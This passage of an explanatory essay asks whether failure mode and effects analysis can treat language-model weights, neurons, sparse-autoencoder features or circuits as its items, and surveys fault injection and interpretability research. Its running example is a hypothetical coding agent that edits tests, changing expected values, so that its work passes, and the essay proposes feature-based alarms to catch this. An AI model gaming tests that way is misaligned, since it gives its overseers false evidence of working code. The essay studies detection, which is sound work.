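An analyst who disabled these neurons one at a time would have rated all four harmless. Qin and colleagues suggest that the drop is so abrupt because the neurons are tightly coupled, and the remaining ones partly make up for a missing one until none are left. The table fits that explanation, but they didn't test the mechanism directly. The severity of the collapse also varies a lot between models, with perplexity reaching 6 × 10<sup>21</sup> in Gemma-7B but only 101 in Qwen2.5-32B after the loss of 45 neurons. The abstract gives the increase as "20 orders of magnitude"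 for a 72-billion-weight model, but that figure comes from Gemma-7B. The larger model's perplexity went from 10 to about 22,000.

The military standard's exception for undetectable failures would apply here, since a rise in perplexity from 17.9 to 18.5 would probably go unnoticed. But the exception covers only second failures, and the analyst would have to continue to a fourth. By Qin and colleagues' count, the model has about 62 million neurons. Testing all of the nearly two quadrillion pairs would not have revealed the problem, and only a guided search like theirs would find it.

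### Three rows from real measurements

With these data, an analyst can fill in a worksheet almost as confidently as for the pressure gauge. The measurements below come from Yu, Chai, Qin and their colleagues, and the controls are ordinary hardware practice, added for illustration.

| Item | Function | Failure mode | Local effect | System effect | Controls | β |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One weight in layer 2 of Llama-7B (row 3968, column 7003) | Multiply its input by the stored value | Reads as zero | Giant activation shrinks by 75% | Accuracy falls from 70% to 35% | Checksum; spare copy of the weight | 1.00 |
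| Output layer of Qwen3-0.6B | Turn the last activations into one score per token | A flipped bit leaves a wrong value in its output | Scores differ from the golden run | Wrong output in more than 18% of such cases | Compute the layer twice and compare | Over 0.18 |
| One critical neuron in Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct | Pass on the weighted sum of its inputs | Stuck at zero | One value missing from the layer's output | Perplexity rises by 0.6 at most; collapse if the other three fail too | Regular check of stored weights | Near 0 alone, 1.00 with the other three |

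The rows meet the five requirements, at least for hardware faults. The coordinates give each item a boundary, and its function is to do arithmetic that engineers specified before training. The failure modes are few, since a stored bit can only flip or stick, and a 32-bit weight has 32 bits. The analyst can trace effects by comparing each layer with the fault-free golden run. In simple cases, the effect on the output is the error in the weight multiplied by that weight's input. *Rotated Robustness* (2026) shows this in OPT-125M, a small language model. Most random bit flips did almost nothing, but the catastrophic ones it traced had hit weights fed by one input channel, whose activation reached about 6 while its neighbours stayed within 0.2 of zero.

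The critical units are very stable across inputs, but training a model from scratch does not preserve them. Qin and colleagues found the same critical neurons in a model whatever the text or language, as long as the text ran to more than ten tokens, and further training left them in place. Llama-2 7B has the same number of weights as Llama-7B, but its super weight is in layer 1 at different coordinates. In *Understanding Fault Tolerance of Adversarially Robust Pruned Models*, Dangarikar and Merkel (2026) trained a small digit-reading network five times, each from a new random start, and fixed 40 per cent of its weights at zero. Accuracy averaged 70 per cent, with a standard deviation of 31 points. They attributed the spread to which weights the faults happened to hit. An analyst would therefore keep the row's layout for a new version of the model but measure its numbers again.

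Analysts can even estimate the criticality number by injecting faults. In *Analyzing the Single Event Upset Vulnerability of Binarized Neural Networks*, Souvatzoglou, Papadimitriou and colleagues (2021) injected about 194,000 faults into the configuration memory of a chip running a small digit-reading network. Of these, 93.6 per cent had no effect on the output, about 5 per cent altered it without changing the answer, 1.2 per cent crashed the system and 0.2 per cent made the network give the wrong digit. If radiation flipped 500 such bits per million hours (an invented rate), the analyst would expect about 25 harmless disturbances, six crashes and one wrong digit in that time. A smaller campaign of about 16,000 faults gave similar shares, so a team needn't spend months on this.

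### Correct arithmetic and edited tests

Suppose the coding agent changes 366 to 365 in the test file while running on flawless hardware, so every weight reads back as stored and every layer multiplies and adds correctly. If the worksheet has a row for each layer, each function cell contains something like "compute the weighted sums correctly". Every layer has performed that function, even though the invoices still come out a day short.

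Using the golden run as the standard makes this worse, because it compares the network only with itself. Chai and colleagues count any changed token as a silent error. If the undamaged agent edits the test and a bit flip leads it to repair the leap-day bug instead, they would count the repair as a silent error. Beyer and colleagues ran into a mild version of this problem. Their traffic-sign network was right about 96 per cent of the time, and its results under fault looked better when compared with the golden run than with the true labels, because the golden-run comparison did not count the network's ordinary mistakes.

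An analyst could drop the golden run and judge each output by whether the final program is correct. This would correctly count the 30 edited tests in 1,000 tasks as failures. But those failures would occur with every part intact, so the analyst would have no broken part to enter in the item cell.

### Neurons with several jobs

The remaining option is to replace "compute a weighted sum" with something more specific, such as "recognise test files". This isn't promising for a layer, since everything the network does passes through each layer. A single neuron looks more promising, because some neurons respond mainly to one recognisable thing. Many others are polysemantic, meaning they respond to several unrelated things. A neuron might be active for test files, Portuguese text and lists of chemical elements, and an analyst who watched it only on programming tasks would miss the other two.

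The leading explanation is superposition. A network can represent more properties of its input than it has neurons if it gives each property a direction in the space of activations instead of a neuron of its own. Take a layer with two neurons and three properties: A, the code deals with dates; B, the open file is a test; C, the text is in Portuguese. Let their directions be 120 degrees apart:

$$A = (1,\,0) \qquad B = \left(-\tfrac12,\,\tfrac{\sqrt3}{2}\right) \qquad C = \left(-\tfrac12,\,-\tfrac{\sqrt3}{2}\right)$$

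The first number in each pair is the activation of neuron 1 and the second is that of neuron 2. To check for a property, the next layer multiplies the activations by the matching numbers in that property's direction, adds the results and sets a negative total to zero. When only B is present, the activations are (−0.5, 0.87) and the totals are −0.5 for A, 1 for B and −0.5 for C, so the next layer finds only B. When A and B are both present, each gives a weaker signal of 0.5. The scheme works as long as few properties are present at once, which is usually true of text. With thousands of neurons, far more directions than neurons can be nearly at right angles to each other, so the interference between any two can be small.

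Now suppose neuron 2 fails and stays at zero. A is unaffected. When B is present, the activations are (−0.5, 0), and the checks for B and C both give 0.25. They give the same result when C is present, so the network can no longer tell a test file from Portuguese. The failure mode and its effect are easy to identify, but it is hard to say what neuron 2 was for, because it helps to represent two properties that each also depend on neuron 1. A row headed "the neuron that recognises test files" would not accurately describe either neuron.

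Zeroing a neuron can also understate its influence. Qin and colleagues mention work by Gong and others in which amplifying extremely polysemantic neurons strongly steered a model's behaviour, although masking them had only a modest effect. An analyst who zeroed such neurons in the coding agent might conclude that they have nothing to do with editing tests. If the network does keep its properties in directions, those directions are the natural candidates for units, and researchers try to recover them with tools such as sparse autoencoders.

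## Learned features as the units

Researchers can't read these directions from a network's weights, so they train a second, much simpler network, called a sparse autoencoder (SAE), to find them. The SAE rewrites the activations at one place in the model as a sum of a few directions from a large dictionary. Each direction in the dictionary is a learned feature. Training the SAE does not change the model under study.

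### Reconstruction and sparsity

Let x be the list of activations that the model computes at one layer for one token. The SAE gives each of its m features a strength f<sub>i</sub>, then uses the strengths to rebuild x:

$$f = \mathrm{ReLU}(W_{enc}\,x + b_{enc}) \qquad \hat{x} = b_{dec} + \sum_{i=1}^{m} f_i\, d_i$$

ReLU sets negative numbers to zero, so a feature is either inactive or present to some positive degree. The vector d<sub>i</sub> is the feature's direction, with its length fixed at 1. Training adjusts the SAE to minimise

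$$\mathcal{L} = \lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert^2 + \lambda \sum_{i=1}^{m} f_i$$

The first term is the reconstruction error, and the second is the sparsity penalty, weighted by λ. Some newer designs, called TopK, drop the penalty and keep only the k largest strengths for each token.

In the two-neuron layer with three directions (A for dates, B for test files, C for Portuguese), the activations are (−0.5, 0.87) when only B is present. The strengths (0, 1, 0) rebuild them perfectly, but so do (5, 6, 5), because A, B and C add up to zero. With λ = 0.1, the penalty is 0.1 for the first set of strengths and 1.6 for the second, so the penalty makes training favour the first set, which a person can read.

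To interpret a feature, researchers collect the texts on which it is most active and write a label, or have a language model write one. Early SAEs on small models produced features for subjects such as DNA sequences and legal terminology, and later teams trained SAEs on GPT-4 and Claude 3 Sonnet. The features resembled a parts list, since each had an exact address and many had a recognisable subject. *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* (Paulo and Belrose, 2025) recounts the hope that SAEs would enumerate all of a model's features, which might have let developers check, for instance, that the model would never lie.

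### Choosing the size of the dictionary

The researcher has to choose m before training. Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, tested whether any choice gives the right list. They call a set of units canonical if it is unique, complete and atomic, meaning that its units can't be split into smaller ones. The items in an FMEA need to meet much the same conditions. Without a unique list, two analysts of the same model would fill in different worksheets.

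Leask and colleagues trained eight SAEs on one layer of GPT-2 small, with dictionaries ranging from 768 to 98,304 features. For each of the 1,536 features in the second-smallest SAE, they found the nearest direction in the smallest by cosine similarity, which is 1 for directions that coincide and 0 for directions at right angles. The best match scored below 0.7 for 657 of these features.

The next step, called stitching, adds a feature from the larger SAE to the smaller SAE's reconstruction and measures the error again. The error grows if the smaller SAE already has the feature's information, because the reconstruction then contains it twice, and shrinks if the information is new. Features with no close match in the smaller SAE tended to shrink the error, and adding all of them cut it by almost 10 per cent. One of these features is active on the phrase "make sure". Its nearest neighbours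 in the smaller SAE have a cosine similarity of only about 0.3 with it, and the smaller SAE reconstructs activations considerably worse where the feature is active.

So the smaller dictionary is incomplete. The 0.7 cut-off is a rule of thumb, and Leask and colleagues lowered it to 0.4 for two SAEs on Google's Gemma 2 2B after looking at the data. The count of 657 would change with the cut-off, but the fall in the error was measured directly.

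Larger dictionaries reduce the error, which was still falling at the largest size. The mean squared error was 2.72 with 768 features, 1.21 with 49,152 and 1.14 with 98,304, so using 128 times as many features removed 58 per cent of the error. With two failure modes per feature, an FMEA using the largest dictionary would have nearly 200,000 rows for one layer of a very small model.

### Features made of other features

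A larger dictionary can also list a combination of properties as a separate feature, as the two-neuron layer can illustrate. Suppose the open file is a test and the code deals with dates, so A and B are both present and the activations are (0.5, 0.87). An SAE with three features needs a strength of 1 on each of A and B, for a penalty of 0.2. If the dictionary has room for a fourth feature, training can give it the direction (0.5, 0.87), which also has length 1. This "test file about dates" feature reproduces the activations by itself, for a penalty of 0.1. The parts list then has four features, although the network still represents only the original three properties.

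Leask and colleagues give a similar example with three colours and three shapes, where a small SAE might learn the six basic features and a large one the nine combinations, such as "blue square". To see whether this happens in practice, they trained a meta-SAE, an SAE trained on the directions of another SAE. They used the 49,152 directions of a GPT-2 dictionary and allowed 2,304 meta-features. Each original feature used about four of these on average.

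Leask and colleagues decomposed the feature for Albert Einstein into meta-features for science and scientists, famous people, space and astronomy, Germany, electricity, and words starting with a capital E. The feature for the Android operating system decomposed into meta-features for mobile phones, operating systems and, less obviously, Californian cities. They then showed GPT-4o-mini the descriptions of a feature's meta-features and asked it to pick the feature from five candidates. It was right for 73 per cent of 1,000 features, compared with 20 per cent expected from guessing.

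This is good evidence that many large-dictionary features are composites, but it doesn't show everything they are made of. The meta-SAE explained only 55.47 per cent of the variance in the directions, so the Einstein feature may well contain something specific to Einstein. The meta-features did resemble the features of ordinary small SAEs, and swapping one kind for the other reduced accuracy only slightly. Dictionaries of either size are therefore a problem for the analyst. A small one leaves parts out, while a large one has rows for Einstein and for other German scientists that probably share ingredients. Damage to one ingredient would then show up in many rows at once, which FMEA's rule of one failure at a time doesn't allow for.

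### Features that stay silent

Splitting is a milder effect of dictionary size, in which one broad feature in a small dictionary becomes several narrower ones in a large dictionary. In *A is for Absorption*, Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024) found an SAE on Gemma 2 2B with separate features for words beginning with a lower-case "l" and with a capital "L". An analyst can work with split features, much as a car's FMEA may have one row for all the brakes or one for each wheel's brake.

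Absorption does more damage, because the broad feature remains in the dictionary but no longer covers all its cases. In another SAE on the same model, Chanin and colleagues found a feature that seemed to mean "starts with S" and was active on most such words, but not on "short". The model could still spell the word, so they set features to zero one at a time to see which carried the first letter. A feature for the word "short" had by far the largest effect. Its direction contained a small component of "starts with S", and when they removed just that component, the effect disappeared.

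The sparsity penalty causes absorption. "Short" always starts with S, so an SAE that puts both facts into one feature can leave the general "starts with S" feature off and be penalized for one activation instead of two. Chanin and colleagues reproduced the effect with four invented features in a 50-dimensional space. When the features occurred independently, the SAE recovered all four perfectly. When the second feature occurred only with the first, the SAE's version of the first stayed off whenever the second was present. They found absorption in every language-model SAE they tested, including hundreds of published ones, and changing the size or sparsity did not remove it.

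This is a problem for an FMEA because nothing in the network has failed. The network still represents the S in "short", and only the SAE's reading of it is wrong. An analyst who records this as a network failure makes the same mistake as one who sees a pressure cooker's gauge at zero while the pressure is normal and records a fault in the vessel.

Absorption needs a hierarchy of features, but features can also miss cases for other reasons. In *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, Tian, Tian and Hu (2025) collected 15 texts that activate each feature, had a language model write ten new texts of the same kind, and recorded the share of new texts that activated the feature. That share averaged 0.92 to 0.94 for dictionaries of about 65,000 features and 0.85 to 0.87 for dictionaries of about a million.

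Some features with clear labels had low sensitivity. Of 1,347 features with very good interpretability scores, 82 were active on half the new texts or fewer, and 23 on a fifth or fewer. Bad test texts don't seem to explain this. Blinded human judges rated 79 per cent of the texts that had failed to activate a feature as indistinguishable from its real examples, compared with 83 per cent of genuine examples. The averages probably overstate the SAEs' sensitivity, because Tian and colleagues had to exclude rare features and those that depend on longer contexts, which made up 51 per cent of features at the smaller size and 79 per cent at the larger.

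### Two runs on one network

Salay and colleagues worried that retraining a network would change its internal structure. Even if the network stays the same, two analysts who train SAEs on it can get different lists of features, because SAE training starts from random numbers and the seed that generates them affects which features the SAE learns.

Paulo and Belrose trained pairs of SAEs that differed only in their random seed. They counted a feature as shared if it had a partner in the other SAE with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7, both in the direction it adds and in the weights that detect it. On a layer of Meta's Llama 3 8B, with dictionaries of 131,000 features, the two runs shared 30 per cent of their features. On the small model Pythia 160M, with 32,000 features, they shared 42 per cent. Across nine runs on Pythia, about 35 per cent of one run's features appeared in none of the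 other eight. Some of these features had good explanations, so they weren't all meaningless. The overlap shrank as the dictionaries grew, so using a larger dictionary to make the list of features more complete also makes it less repeatable.

Leask and colleagues had found a much better match, 94 per cent, between GPT-2 dictionaries of equal size. SAE design probably explains much of the difference, since Paulo and Belrose also got more overlap from SAEs with a plain sparsity penalty than from TopK SAEs. Paulo and Belrose's test for a match was also stricter.

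The most thorough data come from Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), who trained 96 TopK SAEs on one layer of GPT-2 for *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*. On average, a feature reappeared in about 75 per cent of the other runs. They called a feature stable if it reappeared in at least 95 per cent of runs and unstable if it reappeared in at most 5 per cent. The results below are for several designs, each with 16,384 features and roughly 60 active per token. The unexplained column is the share of variance in the activations that the SAE does not reconstruct.

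| SAE design | Unexplained | Stable features | Unstable features |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain sparsity penalty | 16.7% | 81.0% | 0.3% |
| HierarchicalTopK | 12.4% | 71.6% | 2.8% |
| JumpReLU | 11.6% | 62.0% | 3.4% |
| TopK | 10.8% | 52.2% | 9.8% |

At least among these designs, an analyst has to choose between a more repeatable list of features and a more complete one. Longer training doesn't remove the instability, since the share of unstable features in the main set-up levelled off at about 8 per cent even after ten billion tokens.

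The stable features carry most of the information. Gerasimov and colleagues found that removing stable features worsened the model's predictions much more than removing four times as many unstable ones. The unstable features mostly respond to surface details such as punctuation and word fragments. As a group, they occupy much the same region of the activation space in every run, although each run divides the region differently. An analyst could treat the region as a single item, but it would be hard to describe its function more specifically than "assorted spelling and punctuation".

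Gerasimov and colleagues also pooled features from several runs, kept the ones most likely to reappear, and built new dictionaries from them. After brief further training, the new dictionaries matched the reconstruction quality of ordinary ones. This is probably the best available remedy for an FMEA, though it requires training several SAEs for each layer. It makes the list reproducible for a fixed network. The seed experiments don't show whether the same features would reappear if the network itself were retrained, which is a harder test.

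### The part that no feature explains

In the GPT-2 experiments, the SAE leaves 10 to 17 per cent of the variance unexplained. This seems to matter little. When Leask and colleagues replaced GPT-2's activations with the reconstructions from their largest dictionary, the model kept about 98 per cent of the predictive performance that it would have lost with the layer set to zero.

An average over ordinary text is weak evidence about rare behaviour, which is where SAEs do worst. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) made artificial activations out of 3,200 known features, most of them rare, and trained four kinds of SAE with exactly the right dictionary size and sparsity. All four explained about 71 per cent of the variance, but three found only 7 to 9 per cent of the true features and the best found 43 per cent. The features they found were almost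 all among the most frequent. The coding agent edits tests in 30 of 1,000 tasks, and the decision may take only a few tokens in each, so its cause could easily be in the part of the activations that the SAE doesn't explain.

Chanin and colleagues, like many others who experiment with SAEs, add the remainder back after changing a feature so that the model otherwise runs normally. An analyst can do the same and give the remainder its own row in the FMEA table. The remainder has an exact boundary, since it is the activation x minus the SAE's reconstruction, but it has no description and no list of failure modes.

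Korznikov and colleagues also questioned whether the features an SAE does find belong to the network at all. They trained SAEs on Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3 8B but required each feature direction to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its random starting value. These SAEs scored about as well as fully trained ones on how well a language model could label their features (0.87 against 0.90), on detecting known concepts (0.69 against 0.72) and on editing facts (0.73 against 0.72).

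This result is less damning than it sounds, because the 0.8 rule left these SAEs a fair amount of room to learn. A direction that must keep a similarity of 0.8 with its starting point can begin at right angles to a useful direction and still turn until its similarity with that direction reaches 0.6. When Korznikov and colleagues froze the directions completely, the explained variance fell from 0.85 to 0.58. They present their result as a criticism of the benchmarks, not of SAEs as such. For an FMEA, though, a sensible label is still weak evidence that the network has a corresponding part. Gerasimov and colleagues trained SAEs on a GPT-2 with random weights, which had learned nothing, and found that the features could still get high scores for their explanations, but few reappeared under a new seed. An analyst should therefore check that a feature reappears before giving it a row in the FMEA.

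### Atomic interpretable units

Zhang and Wang (2026), in *Rethinking SAE Evaluation*, try to define a good dictionary before measuring anything. They want its features to be atomic interpretable units that match concepts one to one, and they derive five criteria from this. The features should not duplicate each other, should cover all the concepts, and should each stand for one thing. No feature should be permanently inactive, and only a few should be active on any input.

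These criteria are close to what an FMEA requires of its item column, and they make the problem of dictionary size precise. Every layer has some ideal number of features. A dictionary with fewer must omit or merge concepts, and one with more has surplus features that are dead or duplicates. But nobody knows this number for a real language model because, as Zhang and Wang accept, nobody can observe the full set of concepts.

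One study tested more than 600 SAEs, paying special attention to the features that account for most of the activation. A language model read each feature's description and ranked three texts by how strongly they activate the feature. It got the order exactly right 61.8 per cent of the time for the dominant quarter of features and 64.1 per cent for the rest (guessing would give about 17 per cent). The gap is small, and it wasn't significant for two of the seven designs. More worryingly, a dominant feature in the median SAE had 1.64 times as many near-duplicates as the average active feature.

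Such duplicates can be hard to spot because they may be active on different texts. In an SAE on Pythia 160M, one feature responds to "the" and another to possessives such as "whose". In a sample, they were active 316 and 57 times, but only seven times together. Zhang and Wang found that adding either feature's direction to the model's activations raised the score of the same target word in most of the prompts they tried. An FMEA would list the two features in separate rows, with different triggers and nearly the same effect. Mohr faced a similar problem with an engine belt that drives two systems, though in that case the shared part was visible.

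### A row for the "test file" feature

Suppose the company trains an SAE with 65,536 features on one layer of its coding agent and finds a feature that is active when the open file is a test. An analyst can do more with this feature than with the blank cells of the original test-editing row.

| Cell | Entry | Can the analyst fill it? |
|---|---|---|
| Item | Feature 20,417 of 65,536 at layer 12 | Yes, for this one dictionary |
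| Function | Be active whenever the open file is a test | Only by describing what the feature already does |
| Failure modes | Inactive on a test file; active on ordinary code | Yes |
| Cause | A narrower feature, such as "test file about dates", has taken over | Sometimes, by removing features one at a time |
| Local effect | Layer 12 no longer signals a test file | Uncertain, since the signal may be in another feature or in the remainder |
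| System effect | Agent edits a test in the belief that it is ordinary code | Yes, by setting the feature to zero and rerunning the tasks |
| Occurrence | Share of test files on which the feature is inactive | Yes, for the kinds of file in the sample |
| Controls | Alarm when the feature is active while the agent writes to a file | Yes |

The function cell is the weak one, because the analyst inferred its entry from the files on which the feature was active. If the feature is inactive on files written for a particular testing tool, the analyst can record a failure or change the function to "be active on test files other than those". The worksheet provides no reason to prefer either.

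The row also doesn't cover the case that prompted the FMEA. An agent that edits a test presumably represents the file as a test while it does so, so the feature is active when it should be and none of its failure modes occurs. Setting the feature to zero might stop the edits, but it might also leave the agent unable to write the new tests the company wants.

Leask and colleagues still see uses for SAEs. They recommend trying several dictionary sizes and choosing the one that suits the task, such as detecting known properties, removing knowledge or steering a model's behaviour. Their experiments support this, since the best size for detecting a property varied between datasets. Paulo and Belrose similarly call the features a "pragmatically useful decomposition" of the activation space.

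The advice is sound wherever somebody can score the result. The company already knows which 30 tasks had edited tests, so it can train SAEs of several sizes, see which one has features that best separate those tasks from the other 970, and use those features as an alarm. It can also measure false alarms, such as those raised when the agent rightly corrects a faulty test. The alarm belongs in the controls column of a row about the whole agent, where it could lower the detection rating. Using it this way doesn't require claiming that the features are the network's real parts.

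An FMEA can't choose its items that way, because it is supposed to find failures nobody has thought of yet, so there is nothing to score the dictionary against. The dictionary size that is best for catching edited tests may merge or omit the feature behind the next problem. The company could still pick one dictionary, archive it with the model and treat it as the official drawing. That would fix the number of rows and make the worksheet repeatable, which would help with record-keeping. It would not supply the missing features or define what any listed feature is supposed to do, which the worksheet needs in order to say how that feature could fail.

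Even a reliable "test file" feature accounts for only part of the edit. The agent also has to detect that the test failed, find the expected value and replace it, so the analyst would need to know how features at one layer affect those at the next.

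## Circuits as the units

A circuit is a subset of a network's parts and connections that accounts for one behaviour. Of the candidate units, it comes closest to a component with a specific function, because researchers who describe a circuit usually say what each part does and which parts it feeds. An analyst could copy those descriptions into the function and effects columns.

A circuit's parts are mostly attention heads and feed-forward blocks. A feed-forward block processes each token separately, while an attention head moves information between tokens. At each token, the head gives a weight to that token and every earlier one, then copies information from each in proportion to its weight. Every head and block reads the running total of activations and adds its own output to it, so a head in layer 2 can directly affect a head in layer 9.

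### Finding a circuit

GPT-2 small has 144 attention heads, 12 in each of its 12 layers. In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) identified the ones it uses to complete sentences like "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". The right answer here is "Mary", the indirect object. On sentences of this kind, the model gives the indirect object a higher score than the other name 99.3 per cent of the time. They measured performance by the logit difference, which is the model's score for the right name minus its score for the wrong one. The average was 3.56, which makes the right name about 35 times as likely as the wrong one.

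Their main tool was a form of activation patching, which takes three runs of the model:

1. Run the model on the original sentence and save all the activations.
2. Run it on a corrupted sentence that lacks the information needed for the answer. Wang and colleagues put three unrelated names into the same sentence, so that no name was the right one.
3. Run the original sentence again, but replace one head's output with its output from the corrupted run. Let the rest of the calculation proceed and see how far the logit difference falls.

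A large fall means that the model needed that head. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues, 2026) explains that researchers can also patch the other way, restoring one original activation in the corrupted run to test whether that part is sufficient.

Wang and colleagues worked backwards from the output. They patched only the direct link between each head and the output, and found three heads in layers 9 and 10 that contributed strongly to the right answer. On average, these heads gave 59 per cent of their attention to the correct name, and they copied whatever name they attended to. The researchers then patched the inputs of these three heads, which led them to four more, and patched the inputs of those four to trace the circuit further back. The finished circuit has 26 heads.

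| Heads | Number | Role |
|---|---|---|
| Duplicate token, induction and previous token heads | 9 | Detect that "John" has appeared before, and mark where |
| S-inhibition heads (S for subject) | 4 | Steer the name movers' attention away from "John" |
| Name movers | 3 | Copy the remaining name to the output |
| Negative name movers | 2 | Lower the score of the name they attend to |
| Backup name movers | 8 | Copy the name if the name movers are out of action |

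This closely resembles an engineer's parts list, and Wang and colleagues used it to predict a failure. If the circuit works by discarding whichever name appears twice, a sentence that repeats both names should make it fail. They inserted a sentence such as "Mary had a good day" before the final clause, and the model rated the wrong name as more likely 23 per cent of the time, compared with 0.7 per cent normally. When the inserted sentence repeated "John" instead, the rate was 0.4 per cent, so the extra length did not cause the errors.

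This is an encouraging result for an FMEA, although Wang and colleagues concede that someone could have found these sentences without the circuit. It is less clear which head an analyst should blame. The S-inhibition heads attended to the second "Mary" as well as the second "John", which roughly matches the description of how they treat a repeated name. The method of discarding repeated names is at fault, and no single head implements it.

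### Faithfulness, completeness and minimality

Wang and colleagues used three criteria to judge their circuit, one of which was faithfulness. A circuit C is faithful if F(C), the average logit difference with every head outside C knocked out, is close to F(M), the whole model's average logit difference. F(M) was 3.56 and F(C) was 0.46 lower, so the circuit achieved 87 per cent of the model's performance.

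Faithfulness can't detect a missing duplicate. Suppose that a model contains two identical circuits and gives the right answer if either one works. A researcher who finds only one of them will measure perfect faithfulness. Wang and colleagues therefore also require completeness, meaning that the circuit and the model must stay alike when they lose the same parts. For every subset K of the circuit, the following difference should be small:

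$$\lvert F(C \setminus K) - F(M \setminus K) \rvert$$

In the example with two identical circuits, if K is the entire known circuit, removing it leaves nothing in C, but the model still works using the other circuit, so the difference is large.

The 26 heads have about 67 million subsets, too many to test. Wang and colleagues found small differences when they removed random subsets or whole classes of heads. When they searched deliberately for bad subsets, adding one head at a time, they found differences of up to 3.09, or 87 per cent of the original logit difference. Most of those subsets mixed heads from several classes and had no obvious meaning.

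A circuit is minimal if it contains no unnecessary parts. To test each head, Wang and colleagues looked for a set of other heads whose removal would make the loss of that head matter. Every head passed, though removing some of them changed the logit difference by only about 1 per cent of its original value.

A simpler circuit came within 0.1 of the model's performance, while the full circuit came within 0.46. The simpler circuit left out the backup and negative name movers and three of the nine heads that detect the repeated name. An analyst who judged circuits only by their faithfulness to the model would have chosen the simpler one and left 13 of the 26 heads off the FMEA worksheet.

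### Heads that take over

Wang and colleagues found the backup name movers by accident. To check that they hadn't missed any name movers, they knocked out the three they had found. They expected this to break the circuit, but the logit difference fell by only 5 per cent. Other heads that had contributed little before now copied the name to the output. Four of the eight they selected resembled ordinary name movers, and the rest behaved in various ways, such as attending equally to both names.

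They suggested that the cause might be dropout, a training method that switches off random parts of a network and so would reward a model for having spares. In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) showed that this can't be the whole explanation, because they found the same behaviour in a language model with 7 billion weights that Google DeepMind had trained without dropout.

McGrath and colleagues measured the importance of each layer in two ways, on 1,209 factual-recall prompts. The direct effect is what the layer's own output adds to the score of the model's preferred token. The total effect is how much that score changes when they replace the layer's output and let everything after it react. For most layers and prompts, the total effect was smaller than the direct effect. They had expected it to be at least as large, since damage to one layer should also disrupt later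 ones.

When McGrath and colleagues removed an attention layer, a later attention layer often compensated by increasing its contribution. Late feed-forward blocks, which normally lower the preferred token's score, also lowered it less. For middle layers, the two reactions together restored about 70 per cent of the lost score. According to *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024), this self-repair also happens when researchers remove single heads in several families of models, but it is imperfect and varies from prompt to prompt.

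Hardware has backups too, but the designer's diagrams show them, while an analyst studying a network discovers a backup only by removing the part it covers for. The other parts also change their behaviour in response to the failure, which undermines FMEA's rule of one failure at a time. If an analyst knocked out the three name movers, the row would show a 5 per cent drop in performance, although they contribute most to the output in the undamaged model.

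### Two heads and 10,296 pairs

Suppose that two heads in the coding agent, P and Q, can each carry the signal that the open file is a test. A later layer uses this signal to lower the score for overwriting the file. Q adds its signal only when P's is missing, which is how McGrath and colleagues model self-repair in its simplest form. With an invented signal strength of 4:

| Heads removed | Signal from P | Signal from Q | Total |
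|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 0 | 4 |
| P | 0 | 4 | 4 |
| Q | 4 | 0 | 4 |
| P and Q | 0 | 0 | 0 |

An analyst who removes heads P and Q one at a time finds no effect for either and gives both the lowest severity rating. If a later round of training disables both, nothing in the agent stops it from overwriting tests. Measuring the direct effect would have identified P, which supplies the whole signal in the undamaged agent, but would have missed Q.

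The obvious remedy is to remove heads in pairs. In a model with 144 heads, the number of pairs is

$$\frac{144 \times 143}{2} = 10{,}296$$

This is quite feasible for one behaviour in a small model, but it would not have been enough for the indirect-object circuit, where the model kept working after the loss of three name movers. There are 487,344 sets of three heads, and about nine quadrillion sets of eleven, the number of name movers and backups together. The four critical neurons that Qin and colleagues found in a Llama model posed the same problem on a smaller scale. Searching by class of head, as Wang and colleagues did, leaves a manageable number of sets to test, but the analyst must already know the classes.

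### What to put in place of a missing part

Removing a part of a network means putting some other number where its output was, and the choice of number affects the result. The pressure cooker's gauge can illustrate the three usual choices:

- Zero ablation sets the output to zero, like a needle that rests at zero whatever the pressure.
- Mean ablation uses the part's average output over many inputs, like a needle stuck at the average pressure.
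- Resample ablation uses its output on another input, like a gauge connected to the neighbour's cooker.

An operator would soon notice a gauge stuck at zero on a hot cooker but might trust one stuck at a plausible reading. Parts of a network can also react differently depending on how a component fails. Wang and colleagues found that zero ablation, which sets a head's output to zero, gave noisy results, perhaps because later parts rely on the head's average output. They instead replaced the output with its mean over sentences containing three unrelated names, which keeps the information that the head is outputting a name but removes which name it is.

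*Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust* (2024) reports that rerunning Wang and colleagues' test with other choices gave different scores. The circuit looked less faithful under resample ablation than under mean ablation, and averaging over fewer sentences also made it look less faithful. Some methods gave scores above 100 per cent or below zero. With a different method, Wang and colleagues might have found a different circuit and inferred a different algorithm from it.

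A circuit's faithfulness score also depends on whether researchers keep all the connections of the selected heads or only those the search selected. In experiments by Bayat Makou and colleagues, keeping all of them raised a circuit's apparent accuracy by up to 85 percentage points. An analyst who copies a faithfulness score into a worksheet therefore also has to record how the researchers removed the rest of the network.

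Whatever replaces a component's output, ablation experiments mostly imitate loss of function, one of the failure types on the car makers' list. Resample ablation comes closest to another type, unintended function, because the component delivers a plausible signal that belongs to a different input. But a circuit that passes every ablation test may still fail by drifting, working only on some inputs or acting too strongly, and an analyst needs other experiments to detect these failures.

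### Several circuits for one behaviour

Even with the method fixed, more than one circuit may reproduce a network's behavior. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, trained networks small enough to list all their possible circuits. One network, with two hidden layers of three neurons each, learned XOR, which outputs 1 when exactly one of its two inputs is 1. It contained 85 different circuits that each computed XOR perfectly on its own.

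They then interpreted each neuron as a logic gate, such as AND (1 if both inputs are 1) or OR (1 if at least one is). On average, each circuit had 535.8 consistent interpretations. For example, suppose a neuron's activation is 0.1 when both inputs are 0, 0.5 when only one input is 1, and 0.9 when both are. The neuron is an OR gate if the researcher counts anything above 0.3 as a 1, but an AND gate if the cut-off is 0.7.

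This ambiguity affects the function column. Suppose a fault reduces the neuron's activation from 0.9 to 0.5 when both inputs are 1. As an OR gate, the neuron still outputs 1, but as an AND gate it now outputs 0 instead of 1. The analyst would record no failure or a failure for the same event, depending on which interpretation they had picked.

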